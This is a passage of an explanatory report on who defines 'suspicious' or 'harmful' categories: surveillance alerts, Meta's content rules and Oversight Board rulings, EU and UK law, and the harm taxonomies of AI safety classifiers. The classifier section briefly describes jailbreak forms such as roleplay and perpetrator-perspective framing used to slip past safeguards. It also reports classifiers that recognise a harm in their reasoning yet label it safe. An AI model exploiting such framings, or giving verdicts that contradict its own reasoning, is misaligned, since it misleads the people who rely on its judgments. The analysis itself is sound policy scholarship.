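| Labeled events | Researchers and annotators | The list and the examples, but not what the model learned from them | Events on the list | Collecting and labeling video |
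| Departure from normal | Whoever picks the normal footage | The footage, if anyone kept it | Anything unfamiliar, harmless or not | Checking alerts |
| Typed definitions | The user and the model that interprets the text | The text, if the system saves it | Potentially anything the user can describe | Computing power |

Hand-set rules are arguably the easiest to audit. A rule such as "more than five minutes in this zone after 10 p.m." fits in one sentence, and a passenger, a journalist or a judge can dispute it. A government can also fix the list of events in advance, as France's did by decree for its Olympic cameras. Systems that flag departures from normal can catch the widest range of unforeseen events, which matters if the customer fears a kind of attack that has never happened there. But an alert may tell the operator only that the scene was unusual.

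The approaches also differ in how easily a customer can repurpose them. With a fixed list of crimes, the customer has to accept the researchers' priorities or pay somebody to train a new class. With typed definitions, a police department could switch from "person with a knife" to "person with a protest sign" in a few seconds. Rules are somewhere in between, because a customer can draw a loitering zone outside a bank or outside a mosque. Stanley imagines a loitering alarm that stays silent for people who are nicely dressed. Its timer settings would look neutral even though the alarm treated people differently based on their clothes.

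### Willesden Green

Transport for London's trial at Willesden Green station covered safety, accessibility and enforcement. Documents the agency released under freedom of information law list wheelchairs, prams, vaping, people in unauthorized areas, people close to the platform edge, possible fare evasion and weapons. The agency ran the trial and set its aims. Police officers helped by holding a machete and a gun in front of the cameras while the station was closed.

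The team also wanted to detect aggression but lacked enough examples to train a detector. They had the system look for raised arms instead, reasoning that people often raise their arms when they are aggressive. This could also flag someone waving at a friend. The system looked for bicycles too. The Underground allows folding bikes but mostly bans others, so the target was a breach of the rules, which is easier to defend than flagging a bicycle in San Diego merely because it is unfamiliar. But the software couldn't reliably distinguish folding bikes from other bikes.

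Transport for London defended the trial as a way to help staff respond faster, and said it had found no evidence of bias in the data. It blurred faces at first, but partway through the trial it stopped doing so for people suspected of not paying. That changed the trial's purpose as well as its technical setup, since staff can use an alert to find a passenger in a wheelchair without knowing anyone's identity. In early 2024 the agency said it was considering a second phase, and that any wider use would depend on consulting local communities and experts.

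### Hikvision's protest alarms

In December 2022 the Guardian reported that software from the Chinese camera maker Hikvision let police set up alarms for several kinds of protest. The surveillance research firm IPVM had found the list of alarms in technical documents on Hikvision's website. It included "gathering crowds to disrupt order in public places" and "unlawful assembly, procession, demonstration", along with gambling and fire hazards. The list had also included religion and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, but those entries disappeared after IPVM contacted the company.

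Hikvision published the list, but the names of the two protest alarms closely follow those of offenses in China's criminal law, so the legislator had a large part in defining the category. The law doesn't specify how a camera should recognize an unlawful demonstration. Software can count the people in a square, and Stanley found many vendors offering to detect crowds as they form, but the picture doesn't show whether a march has a permit. Such an alarm would either treat any large gathering as a possible offense or rely on an officer to apply the label. The names on the list don't show which happens, or how well the alarms work.

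Hikvision has usually responded to human rights criticism by saying that it takes such reports very seriously and recognizes a responsibility to protect people. That doesn't explain why a camera system needs an alarm for demonstrations. In June 2025 Canada ordered the company to close its business there, citing national security rather than these alarms.

### Flock's movement alerts

Flock Safety sells license plate cameras to police departments across the United States. Its *The Future of Investigations* (February 2025) announced several alerts based on how vehicles move. Plate Swap Insights identifies a license plate that has appeared on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days. Multi-State Insights alerts police "when suspect vehicles have been detected in multiple states". The company justifies this alert by saying that drug trafficking, human trafficking and organized retail theft often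 cross state lines.

One plate on two vehicles is a fairly good sign that something is wrong, since a plate should belong to only one. Crossing a state line is much weaker evidence, because truck drivers, vacationers and people who commute across a border do it too. "Suspect vehicles" could mean cars police already have a reason to look for, in which case the alert only gives them the location. It could also mean cars that are suspect because of the travel itself, and then police get their reason from the software.

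Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, takes it in the second sense. He points to related tools that Flock says can find "patterns of suspicious activity across cities and states" and vehicles that often travel together. He objects that outsiders know nothing about the alerts' logic, training data or error rates, and doubts that any pattern of movement can identify criminals without flagging far more innocent people. Flock's short description doesn't make clear which sense is right, but his doubt seems well founded unless the alert uses much more than state lines.

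Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had set out the company's general defense a month earlier in Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). He argued that elected officials and local agencies decide what is acceptable, that officers must enter a reason for every search, and that the system keeps each search permanently in an audit trail. Flock Safety's *Smarter, Not Scarier* (2025) adds that another Flock product, Flock Nova, does not use AI to predict crimes and that all its features are optional.

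This defense works better for searches than for alerts. When an officer looks up a plate, the officer supplies the suspicion and can be asked to justify it. With Multi-State Insights, Flock chose the pattern, and a police department can only decide whether to use it. The audit trail has weaknesses even for searches. The ACLU of Maine reports that officers often enter vague reasons such as "investigation" or "susp", and that one Oregon department entered "investigation" 111 times in September 2025. Langley's statement also promised a tool to identify police officers' own "unusual or suspicious search activity", which would require Flock to define suspicious behavior a second time.

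Flock also sells a tool, FreeForm, that lets officers type a description of what they want to find, such as a "blue SUV with a racing stripe". The company said a moderation policy would keep searches to objective criteria. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used it at least hundreds of times to look for people, such as a "person on skateboard". Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Race may be part of a witness's description, so a filter for "objective" words might not catch a search that singles people out unfairly.

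In August 2026, after criticism from lawmakers in both parties, Flock announced changes to its platform. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report that Langley said cities could now block outside searches tied to immigration. The company also cut its standard retention period from a month to a week, according to the ACLU, although agencies can still choose a longer period and preserve data tied to a case number. A shorter period should leave the multi-state alert with less travel history, but it doesn't change what the alert flags as suspicious.

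The older vocabulary still appears in police search logs. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, September 2026) reports on 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot.

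## Writing a platform's rules on harmful content

A police department can switch on a vendor's alert without seeing a definition of "suspicious". A large social media platform needs more explicit definitions, because thousands of moderators in different countries have to reach the same verdict on the same post. It therefore writes a policy, usually with a fairly short version for the public and a much longer one for moderators. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has disclosed a good deal about how it writes both.

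### From gut feeling to rulebook

Facebook's early moderators had about a page of things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, with no explanation. Charlotte Willner, one of them, recalled that most of her training came down to removing whatever made her feel bad.

Facebook's moderators could rely on gut feelings while they and most of the users were American college students. By 2010 the company had users around the world and moderators in Dublin and Hyderabad, whose gut feelings didn't always match. Dave Willner, who wrote most of the first full rulebook in 2009, thought that words like "racist" and "mean" were value judgments that forty moderators would never apply consistently. He replaced them with descriptions of things a moderator could see. In his example, moderators can't reliably follow an instruction to delete photos of ugly clothes, but they can if the instruction is to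 delete photos of orange hats. His first draft ran to about 15,000 words, and the document later grew to more than eighty pages.

The test for threats is typical. Moderators removed a threat if it had at least three of four details: a time, a place, a method and a specific target. A threat to stab a named woman at a frat party had a method, a target and a place, so they removed it. They left up a threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve because nobody could carry it out.

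Legal theorists would say that Facebook moved from standards ("don't drive too fast") to rules (a limit of 65 miles per hour). Rules are easier to apply and require less judgment, but they catch some harmless cases and miss some bad ones, as a loitering timer does. Facebook's training material in Hyderabad mixed the two. It listed observable features of unacceptable sexual pictures, but also included an instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual. Within a day or two, moderators were deleting photos of open-mouthed kissing.

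Even when a company writes observable rules, somebody at headquarters still has to make the judgments behind them, such as deciding that orange hats are ugly. At Facebook, those people mostly had American ideas about free speech. Some judgments also depend on facts that moderators can't see. Bullying usually involves a difference in power and a history between two people, and a reported post may show neither. Facebook decided to rely on the target's word. If a private individual said that a post was about them and they didn't like it, Facebook removed it. Jud Hoffman, who ran global policy at the time, was sure that some people abused this. Meta's rules still include a narrower version of the policy.

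### How Meta changes a rule

A new rule usually begins when someone notices a gap. According to Meta's *How we update the Community Standards*, this may be a researcher, an outside group, a journalist or the operations staff who enforce the existing rules. The content policy team then drafts options, while another team estimates their effects worldwide and builds the technology to detect violations. A third team consults outsiders, and Meta posts a summary of those conversations next to the revised rule.

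Facebook used to take decisions about its content rules to a meeting held every two weeks, which its *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018) describes. Policy staff from 11 offices joined lawyers, product managers, counterterrorism specialists and the communications team. Staff gave a short "heads up" when they began work on an issue, and a recommendation once they had data and options. Facebook published minutes of the meetings, but the participants were its own employees.

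One of these recommendations concerned the line between people and ideas. Facebook had long removed attacks on people but allowed attacks on institutions and beliefs, so "I hate Muslims" came down while "I hate Islam" stayed up. Facebook's *Attacks on Concepts v. People* (2021) records why the company reconsidered. Outside groups thought that attacks on concepts could intimidate people, moderators were enforcing the line inconsistently, and difficult posts kept coming up about conversion therapy, caricatures of Muhammad and "LGBTQ-free zones". After six working groups and 115 conversations with outsiders, the staff had four options:

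- Keep allowing all attacks on concepts. This was the easiest to operate.
- Judge each post in its local context, using signals such as an approaching election, recent violence against the group, or the speaker's power and following.
- Remove the most severe attacks on any concept.
- Remove all attacks on sexual orientation, gender identity and religion, but not on other concepts.

They recommended the second option but conceded that it was "inherently inequitable" because only posts escalated to specialist staff would get this treatment. Facebook had asked 115 times and learned who would object to each option, but the consultation hadn't produced agreement, so it still had to choose. Free speech advocates and religious dissenters wanted to keep the existing rule. A person who has left a religion may have good reason to attack it. Others thought that for some groups the person and the concept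 can't be separated.

A rule that looks even-handed can also affect groups unequally. At a January 2019 meeting, Facebook staff considered relaxing the rules on attacks based on gender, after complaints that the company was deleting posts such as "men are trash". According to meeting notes published by Facebook (2019), the policy sorted attacks into tiers. Tier 1 covered violent and dehumanizing speech, while Tiers 2 and 3 covered milder attacks, such as statements of inferiority or calls for exclusion. One option would have protected gender only from Tier 1 attacks. But men received more of the Tier 1 attacks and women more of the milder ones, so Facebook would have removed more attacks on men than on women. The working group recommended keeping the existing rules. Many women's groups agreed, because they feared a backlash against special protection for women. Many critics objected more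 to inconsistent enforcement than to the rules themselves.

At the same meeting, staff discussed human trafficking. They rejected giving moderators fuller instructions without changing the public text, because the two versions would then differ. That was a sound principle, but the company didn't always follow it, as with its later exceptions for bathrooms and sports.

### Leaving the rules to communities

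Reddit avoids part of this problem. The company sets a fairly short list of rules for the whole site, against things like harassment and threats, and volunteer moderators write further rules for each community. A history forum can delete a one-line joke that a comedy forum would welcome. The two forums' rules don't have to match, and users who dislike a community's rules can start another. The moderators also know their community's slang and regular troublemakers.

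The drawback is that a community's moderators may share its prejudices, and then only the site-wide rules protect anyone else. Members also usually don't elect the moderators. Facebook would struggle to copy the model because so much of its activity happens outside any bounded community. In Dave Willner's example, a Greek user insults Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and a Turkish user reports it. It isn't obvious whose rules should apply.

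### Meta's hateful-conduct rule of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct" and rewrote large parts of it. The policy still has the same basic definition of prohibited speech, a direct attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex or gender identity. Meta mostly changed what counts as an attack. The table draws on the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's decisions, and on CNN's *Calling women 'household objects' now permitted on Facebook* (2025).

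| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the policy | Hate speech creates "intimidation and exclusion" and may promote offline violence | People speak more freely when they don't feel attacked |
| Calling people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation | Banned | Allowed |
| Calling women household objects, or transgender people "it" | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Claiming that a protected characteristic does not or should not exist | Banned | Ban deleted |
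| Calling for exclusion based on sex or gender | Public text allowed it only for health and support groups | Also allowed for restrooms, sports and some schools |

Fortune (2025) noted that slurs, blackface and Holocaust denial remained banned. Meta justified letting users call people mentally ill by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". That reasoning is hard to apply evenly. People argue about religion at least as much, but the exemption covers only gender and sexual orientation, so calling Catholics mentally ill would presumably still break the rule against insults.

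Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the new approach in a video, along with the end of the company's fact-checking program in the United States. He argued that the rules on immigration and gender had fallen out of touch with mainstream discourse and described the recent elections as a cultural tipping point. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, added that people should be able to post what they could hear on television or in Congress. Their argument has some merit, because legislatures were debating who may use which bathroom, and a platform that deletes one side's arguments is taking part in that debate.

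Meta's case is weaker on how it made the change. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board criticized the company for announcing it "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without disclosing any review of the effects on human rights. Meta replied on its case page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, updated June 2025) that it had assessed the risks beforehand and considered mitigations such as user reports. Without a published assessment, outsiders have little way to judge which alternatives it weighed.

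Critics objected to the content as well. Pringle (2025), in *Meta staffers reportedly furious after Mark Zuckerberg's hate speech update*, covered the reaction inside the company. EFF, a digital rights group, first took the video as a sign that Meta would remove less lawful speech, including speech by LGBTQ people. After learning what the new text allowed, it called its first response a mistake and objected that Meta was permitting dehumanizing statements about vulnerable groups. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, pointed out that the rewrite had deleted every mention of offline violence. Without those mentions, a moderator with an unclear case can no longer use the risk of violence to work out what the rule is for.

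Meta also reduced its automated detection of less severe violations, so even where a rule's wording stayed the same, moderators would see fewer posts unless users reported them.

### Two videos and one word

The Oversight Board's main ruling on the change concerned two videos from 2024 that Meta had left up. One showed a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom, with a caption calling her a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The other showed a transgender girl winning a state-level race, named her and called her a "boy who thinks he's a girl".

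The Board's members all agreed that the new policy allowed the posts, but they split over the old one. The majority thought that the ban on denying a group's existence required a categorical statement, such as that nobody is transgender. The minority thought that the captions made such a statement by treating transgender identity as a delusion. Both groups had months to consider the same rule and captions, while a commercial moderator may have seconds. Meta argued that the bathroom post might be aimed at the policy of letting transgender women use women's bathrooms, which brought back the old distinction between people and concepts.

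Meta's rule on bullying bans claims about a private adult's gender identity only if the target personally reports the post. Nine users reported the bathroom video, but the woman in it was not among them. Meta acknowledged that the caption would have violated the rule if she had reported it herself.

The athlete was a minor, so she didn't need to report anything herself. But Meta removed that protection by classing her as a "voluntary public figure", citing an interview she had given to a school newspaper. The Board rejected this reasoning, though the majority reached the same result because she had chosen to compete in a high-profile championship. Even if Meta had found violations, it would have kept both posts up as newsworthy.

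The ruling also revealed exceptions that Meta had not published. Before January 2025, Meta's internal guidance let users call for excluding transgender people from sports, and let specialist staff allow calls to exclude them from bathrooms. The new policy made both exceptions public, which the majority welcomed. Someone comparing only the public versions would therefore overestimate how much Meta's practice on sports changed.

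The Board asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy, arguing that a company's rules must be framed neutrally to be legitimate. Rights groups say the word turns people's identity into an ideology that others can dispute. Meta replied in June 2025 that clear rules sometimes require language that offends some people, and said it would consider the matter. It has since told the Board that it won't remove the word, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. The word appears in the sentence that allows allegations of mental illness, so that permission remains too.

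The policy still applies in other areas. In 2026, the Oversight Board found that a deepfake contained hate speech against refugees and ordered Meta to remove it (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, 2026). In September 2026, the Board took up a case about a Facebook post on African immigrants filling Ukraine's labor shortage (*Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case*, 2026).

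### Definitions in EU and UK law

A legislature that wants platforms to deal with harmful content can define it or borrow a definition from elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act borrows its definition from other laws and has no list of forbidden speech. Content is illegal under the Act if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, whatever the subject. For example, Holocaust denial counts as illegal content in Germany because German criminal law forbids it.

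This leaves the hardest choices to legislators and to courts, which can interpret the laws in public. It also means the category varies by country, which platforms had dealt with before. After a dispute in 2006, YouTube blocked videos in Thailand that mocked the country's king but left them available elsewhere. Moderators also have to judge legality, often from a short post and a complaint.

Much of what Meta calls hateful conduct is lawful in much of the EU. For lawful content, the EU's Digital Services Act mostly regulates procedure. Platforms can set their own rules, but must state them clearly, give reasons when they remove something and let users appeal. The largest platforms must also assess "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and minors. This requirement covers some harm that isn't illegal, which the Act doesn't define precisely.

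Earlier versions of the UK's online safety bill would have imposed duties on the largest platforms over content that was legal but harmful to adults. Critics feared that ministers would in effect decide which lawful opinions platforms should suppress. The government dropped those duties in November 2022. The Online Safety Act 2023 instead requires the largest services to give adults tools to filter some kinds of content and to apply their own terms consistently.

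Parliament listed the kinds of content that count as harmful to children. Services must prevent children from encountering pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. They must protect children from a second group, which includes bullying, serious violence, dangerous stunts, and abuse that targets race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment. A residual category covers other content that presents a material risk of "significant harm" to "an appreciable number of children".

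Some parts of this list are easier to turn into a detector than others. Software can recognize much pornography from the image alone, but "bullying" raises the problem that Hoffman faced, and the list doesn't say how many people make an "appreciable number." A platform also has to find out which viewers are children, because a post may be acceptable for an adult but not for a child.

In *Meta's recent changes to its Hateful Conduct Community Standards*, Sharma (2025) argues that Meta's new rules probably breach the Act because they expose marginalized groups to harm. The argument looks strongest for children, since abuse based on sexual orientation or gender reassignment is on the list. It is weaker for adults because Parliament deliberately left most lawful insults to the platforms' own terms, which Meta had changed.

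### Appeals as a way of revising the definition

Meta set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals from users who have already been through Meta's own appeals process. It began work in 2020 and had 21 members in April 2025. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of case: full reviews, quick rulings in emergencies, and summary decisions on posts where Meta reversed its decision after the Board picked the case.

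Members of Meta's Oversight Board compare each decision with the company's rules and with human rights principles. They ask whether the rule is clear, whether it has a legitimate aim and whether removal is necessary and proportionate. The clarity test resembles the American vagueness doctrine.

The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, but can only recommend changes to the rule behind it. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the Board's recommendations. That figure includes changes Meta has only agreed to consider. In June 2025, Meta was assessing the feasibility of removing the word "transgenderism" from its rules.

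In April 2025 the Board published 11 decisions together. It upheld Meta's original decision in four cases and overturned it in five. The other two were summary decisions on errors Meta had already reversed. The Board looks for cases that test the limits of the rules, so seven errors in 11 cases isn't an estimate of Meta's overall error rate.

The selection also affects whose definition gets tested. Of the 658 public comments on the two gender identity videos, 422 came from the United States and Canada, eight from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one from sub-Saharan Africa. About 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States. The two posts were American, which explains much of the imbalance, but Meta applies the resulting rules worldwide.

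Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board has become more permissive toward discriminatory speech. The Board's April decisions partly support this. The majority allowed posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag to stay up, but ordered the removal of a Polish party's post containing a racist slur and a German post that generalized migrants as gang rapists.

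Article 21 of the Digital Services Act also lets EU users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body, free or for a nominal fee. They can challenge a removal, an account suspension or a platform's refusal to act on a report of illegal content. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine certified bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. The bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms, even for the post in question.

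Most appeals never get that far. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. That 30% isn't the error rate for all moderation, because users mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. But a company that trains a classifier on its moderators' first decisions, without correcting those reversed on appeal, would teach it the moderators' mistakes.

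The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. Pingen puts their total at just over 1,800 reviews. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the nine bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, but only about 3,300 fell within its scope. Its chief executive writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) that the system has enormous potential.

At present, these bodies can more easily find mistakes in applying a rule than change the rule. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes patterns in its cases that point to flawed enforcement. A platform could use such patterns to rewrite an ambiguous rule, much as Facebook's staff once used reports from moderators. But the reviewers need to see the content, and the share of cases in which platforms supply it has stopped rising. In the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms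 can't or won't provide the content.

The Oversight Board ruled on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, but it didn't take up Meta's general approach to disabling accounts until the second half of 2025. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announces a later case on that subject, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name.

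## Writing the harm categories for a safety classifier

The policy behind a safety classifier is usually a list of harm categories, such as violence, self-harm and fraud, each defined in a line or a paragraph. Raters or other models can use the list to label training examples, a language model can write training examples from it, or a developer can put it in the instructions the classifier reads each time it runs. The method affects who can change a category later. Changing a category that was used only to make training data requires somebody to relabel or regenerate the examples and retrain the model, whereas anyone who can edit the instructions can change a category there quickly.

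### The OpenAI and MLCommons lists

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early list that OpenAI drew up in 2022. The list had five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some categories had finer levels. Under hateful content, threats against a group and derogatory stereotypes counted as undesired, but neutral mentions of someone's group identity and hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them did not.

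OpenAI called the content it wanted to detect "undesired" rather than "harmful", and one reason it gave for filtering was that customers wanted to protect their brands. Its researchers acknowledged that there was no widely agreed way to categorize such content and that context could change whether a text was undesired. Their rules label "I will kill you" as violence, for example, though it may be acceptable in a novel. One level of sexual content covers acts that could be illegal in real life, and according to a footnote, this is based mostly on US law. Developers in other countries who used OpenAI's moderation tool were therefore applying categories based partly on US law.

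OpenAI kept revising its category definitions while annotators were applying them. It held regular sessions on borderline cases and on examples where its outside annotators disagreed with its internal auditors, then rewrote the instructions. It measured the annotators' accuracy against the auditors' labels, so its own staff decided what the categories meant.

A model can fail to learn even a careful definition. An early version of the classifier labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, although the rules didn't call for that. The researchers added 69,000 artificial examples built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was sometimes a social group and sometimes an object such as a "black blanket". The average score for detecting hateful content, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

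Companies later began to share a list of harm categories. MLCommons, an industry consortium known for benchmarks of computing speed, announced a working group on AI safety in October 2023. The first participants came from Anthropic, Coactive AI, Google, Inflection, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Qualcomm, along with academics from Eindhoven, Stanford and Chicago. More people joined later, but the group included companies that sell language models, or the chips to run them, from the start. In April 2024 the group published 13 hazard categories.

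The first version of Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, used six categories that Meta wrote itself. The second version adopted the MLCommons list, and the third added a category for abuse of code-running tools. Some of the MLCommons definitions are narrow. The elections category covers false information about how, when and where to vote, but not political opinions. Defamation has to be verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. A narrow definition protects more speech, but a classifier given only a chat often can't determine whether a claim is false. Meta warned that judging defamation and election content may require up-to-date factual knowledge.

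### A list with other laws in it

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a family of Alibaba classifiers that take their default policy from S-Eval, a set of safety tests that draws on several countries' rules. The Alibaba team reasoned that writing a new standard could introduce its own biases. But borrowing a list also brings in the biases of whoever wrote it, and S-Eval's designers included Alibaba researchers.

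The list has 28 categories. Many, such as weapons, malware and child abuse, would be familiar anywhere. Others cover "illegal assemblies", illegal fundraising and activities that disrupt "economic order", phrases close to the names of offenses in Chinese law. Hikvision's protest alarms had a similar source. Raters would probably disagree about what belongs in the "Social Ethics" category, which covers violations of widely accepted moral standards, such as cheating and "extreme selfishness".

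At Alibaba, one language model labeled each example with a category and a written reason, and a more capable model checked the result. The examples came from public datasets with their own standards, so some changed from safe to unsafe, or the reverse, under the S-Eval list. The team removed some of these, about 10% of the data, to give the classifier a more consistent signal. Reasonable policies presumably differ on the removed examples.

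The choice of list of harm categories affects test scores. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 35 classifiers on the same benchmarks. On S-Eval's basic set of harmful prompts, the larger Alibaba model flagged 81% and Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 36%. Alibaba had trained its model on S-Eval data, which gave it an advantage, but part of the gap probably comes from prompts that S-Eval counts as harmful and Meta's list doesn't cover.

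### Three lists side by side

Oblakov and colleagues' own classifier, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, is a small model for Russian and English. A third current list comes from the gaming platform Roblox, whose classifier Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. The three lists treat the same subjects quite differently:

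| Subject | YuFeng-XGuard | Roblox Guard | HiveTraceGuard-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Incitement to riots or illegal assemblies; ideologies that advocate violence, hatred or overthrowing established systems | "Political Figures and Entities" | Extremist operations, "false authority info" and "military disinfo"; neutral facts are safe |
| Religion | No separate category | "Religious Content" | Hate and terrorist propaganda |
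| Sexual content | Obscene material, child pornography and other illegal sexual information | "Romantic and Sexual Content" | Pornography operations, coercion and abuse of minors |
| Medical advice | Diagnoses, treatment plans or prescriptions without professional qualifications | No separate category | No separate category; neutral medical content is safe |
| Defamation | False information intended to harm a reputation | No separate category | No separate category named |

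Roblox's categories name whole subjects, while the others mostly name a wrong done within a subject. A polite question about a president could fall under "Political Figures and Entities", which may suit a platform with many children but would severely limit a news assistant. "Romantic and Sexual Content" also covers far more than pornography. Read literally, Alibaba's medical category makes any diagnosis by a chatbot harmful, even a correct one, because no chatbot has professional qualifications.

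A safety classifier can also list a category that has few or no test examples. Roblox's public test set has 892 examples of violations, including 81 under political figures but none under religious content. A developer can't use that test to learn how the classifier treats a question about Ramadan.

Oblakov and colleagues match their categories to the MLCommons codes, which makes the lists look more alike than they are. For example, they pair "Politics" with the MLCommons elections category, which covers false voting information, though "Politics" includes military disinformation. Russia has punished the spread of "false information" about its armed forces since 2022, which may be one reason a company serving Russian users would want such a category. A Ukrainian company would presumably define military disinformation differently.

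### "One deployment policy"

Oblakov and colleagues say more openly than most that their list of harm categories "encodes one deployment policy" and doesn't define harm in general. They call categories such as politics and religion "normative rather than technical", and say that what counts as unsafe within them is a product decision. They advise operators with a different policy to relabel the data and retrain.

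This advice seems right, and other developers would do well to give it too, but details of the system make it hard to follow. The team released the model but kept the training data private, so an operator who disagrees has nothing to relabel. The classifier outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so an operator can't see which category caused an alert. Its software also always inserts the built-in policy, and discards without warning any other instructions a developer supplies in the usual place.

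The team kept the labels that came with its sources and had nobody relabel them. Each source had its own conventions, so the labels don't quite follow a single policy. Only about a fifth of the unsafe examples have a category, including 7,621 for cybercrime, 404 for politics and 31 for Nazi propaganda. What the model classifies as unsafe political speech therefore depends a good deal on how people outside the team labeled other datasets for other purposes.

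The paper leaves one further category unnamed and refers readers to a file that comes with the model, so anyone who relied on the paper's table would miss it. That category has 2,948 training examples, more than the politics and religion categories combined.

### Generating examples from a written constitution

Instead of collecting examples and labeling them, a developer can write out the policy in detail and have a language model produce the examples. Anthropic used this method in its Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to stop jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The written policy, or constitution, describes both what to block and what to allow. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the method to a much wider range of harms in a model that anyone can download. It works roughly like this:

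1. The developers write 29 files on kinds of harm and 17 on ordinary harmless subjects. The harms include defamation, regulated professional advice and "politically sensitive content".
2. They divide the files into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists words that it shares with legitimate requests, and the legitimate uses most likely to cause confusion. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation.
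3. A language model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin together. The two share a topic, a style and much of their vocabulary, but differ in what the user wants.
4. The system varies the form, so that the same intention appears as a direct request, a roleplay or a hypothetical question.
5. Automated checks remove poor examples, and the classifier trains on the rest.

A classifier trained on data where "accelerant" appears only in harmful prompts will learn to flag the word, and will then block fire investigators' prompts. The dataset addresses this weakness by including harmless prompts that are close to a harmful category. They make up nearly half of its 1.26 million prompts.

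The language model also has a large part in defining the category, however, because the examples it generates determine where the boundary falls. A person can read the entry for "politically sensitive content" and object to it, but nobody is likely to read more than a small sample of the examples. The instructions for generating them also contain policy. Prompts that take a perpetrator's point of view, whether in fiction, history or the past tense, are to be rejected as jailbreaks wrongly labeled harmless. That closes a common loophole, but it could also lead the classifier to flag a request from a crime novelist who wants to write a chapter from the arsonist's point of view.

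The smaller of the two HaloGuard models wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven benchmarks and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its developers reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were labeling mistakes in the benchmarks. Some probably were, but the benchmarks' creators worked from other policies, so a label that looks wrong under HaloGuard's constitution may be correct under theirs.

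### Policies supplied at run time

Some newer classifiers let the company using them write the policy, much as some camera systems accept a typed definition. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. OpenAI suggested that a video game forum might use it to find posts about cheating.

Nandwana and colleagues at Roblox argue that no single list of harm categories suits every product, since a conversation about dating may be fine in an app for adults and inappropriate in one for children. Their training data included several public datasets, and they kept each dataset's own categories and definitions because they expected a model trained on many lists to work better with a new one. Alibaba had instead smoothed out such differences to make its data consistent.

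*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, pairs the same content with different policies: the whole default list, part of it, a single rule, or a rule with a new exception. It relabels the content under each policy, so the model can't succeed by memorizing which prompts are bad.

Custom policies are attractive because the people who know the product write the rules and can show them to anyone who asks. A children's hospital and a security company can define dangerous information differently. But classifiers don't always follow the policy they receive. *SingGuard* reports about 74% accuracy when rules change, up from 65% for a general-purpose model, and *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that identify a harm in their reasoning and then label it safe.

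SingGuard judges content only against the rules in force, so even if it follows them perfectly, it may label a risk safe because no rule covers it. A deployer who writes a careful policy on fraud but forgets self-harm has in effect permitted self-harm content. It is safer to start from the default list and edit it, but many busy developers will probably skip the editing. The defaults would then matter nearly as much as they did when nobody could change them. SingGuard's defaults include politically sensitive content and animal abuse.

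Deployers can also put their own interests on the list. Roblox's categories include child exploitation and terrorism, but also "Directing Users Off-Platform" and "Independent Advertisement Publishing". A platform has good reasons to stop strangers from luring children to another app, and it may reasonably control its advertising. But a classifier labels all of these as violations, so an outsider who sees only the total can't tell how many involved harm to a user.

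### The same request from different users

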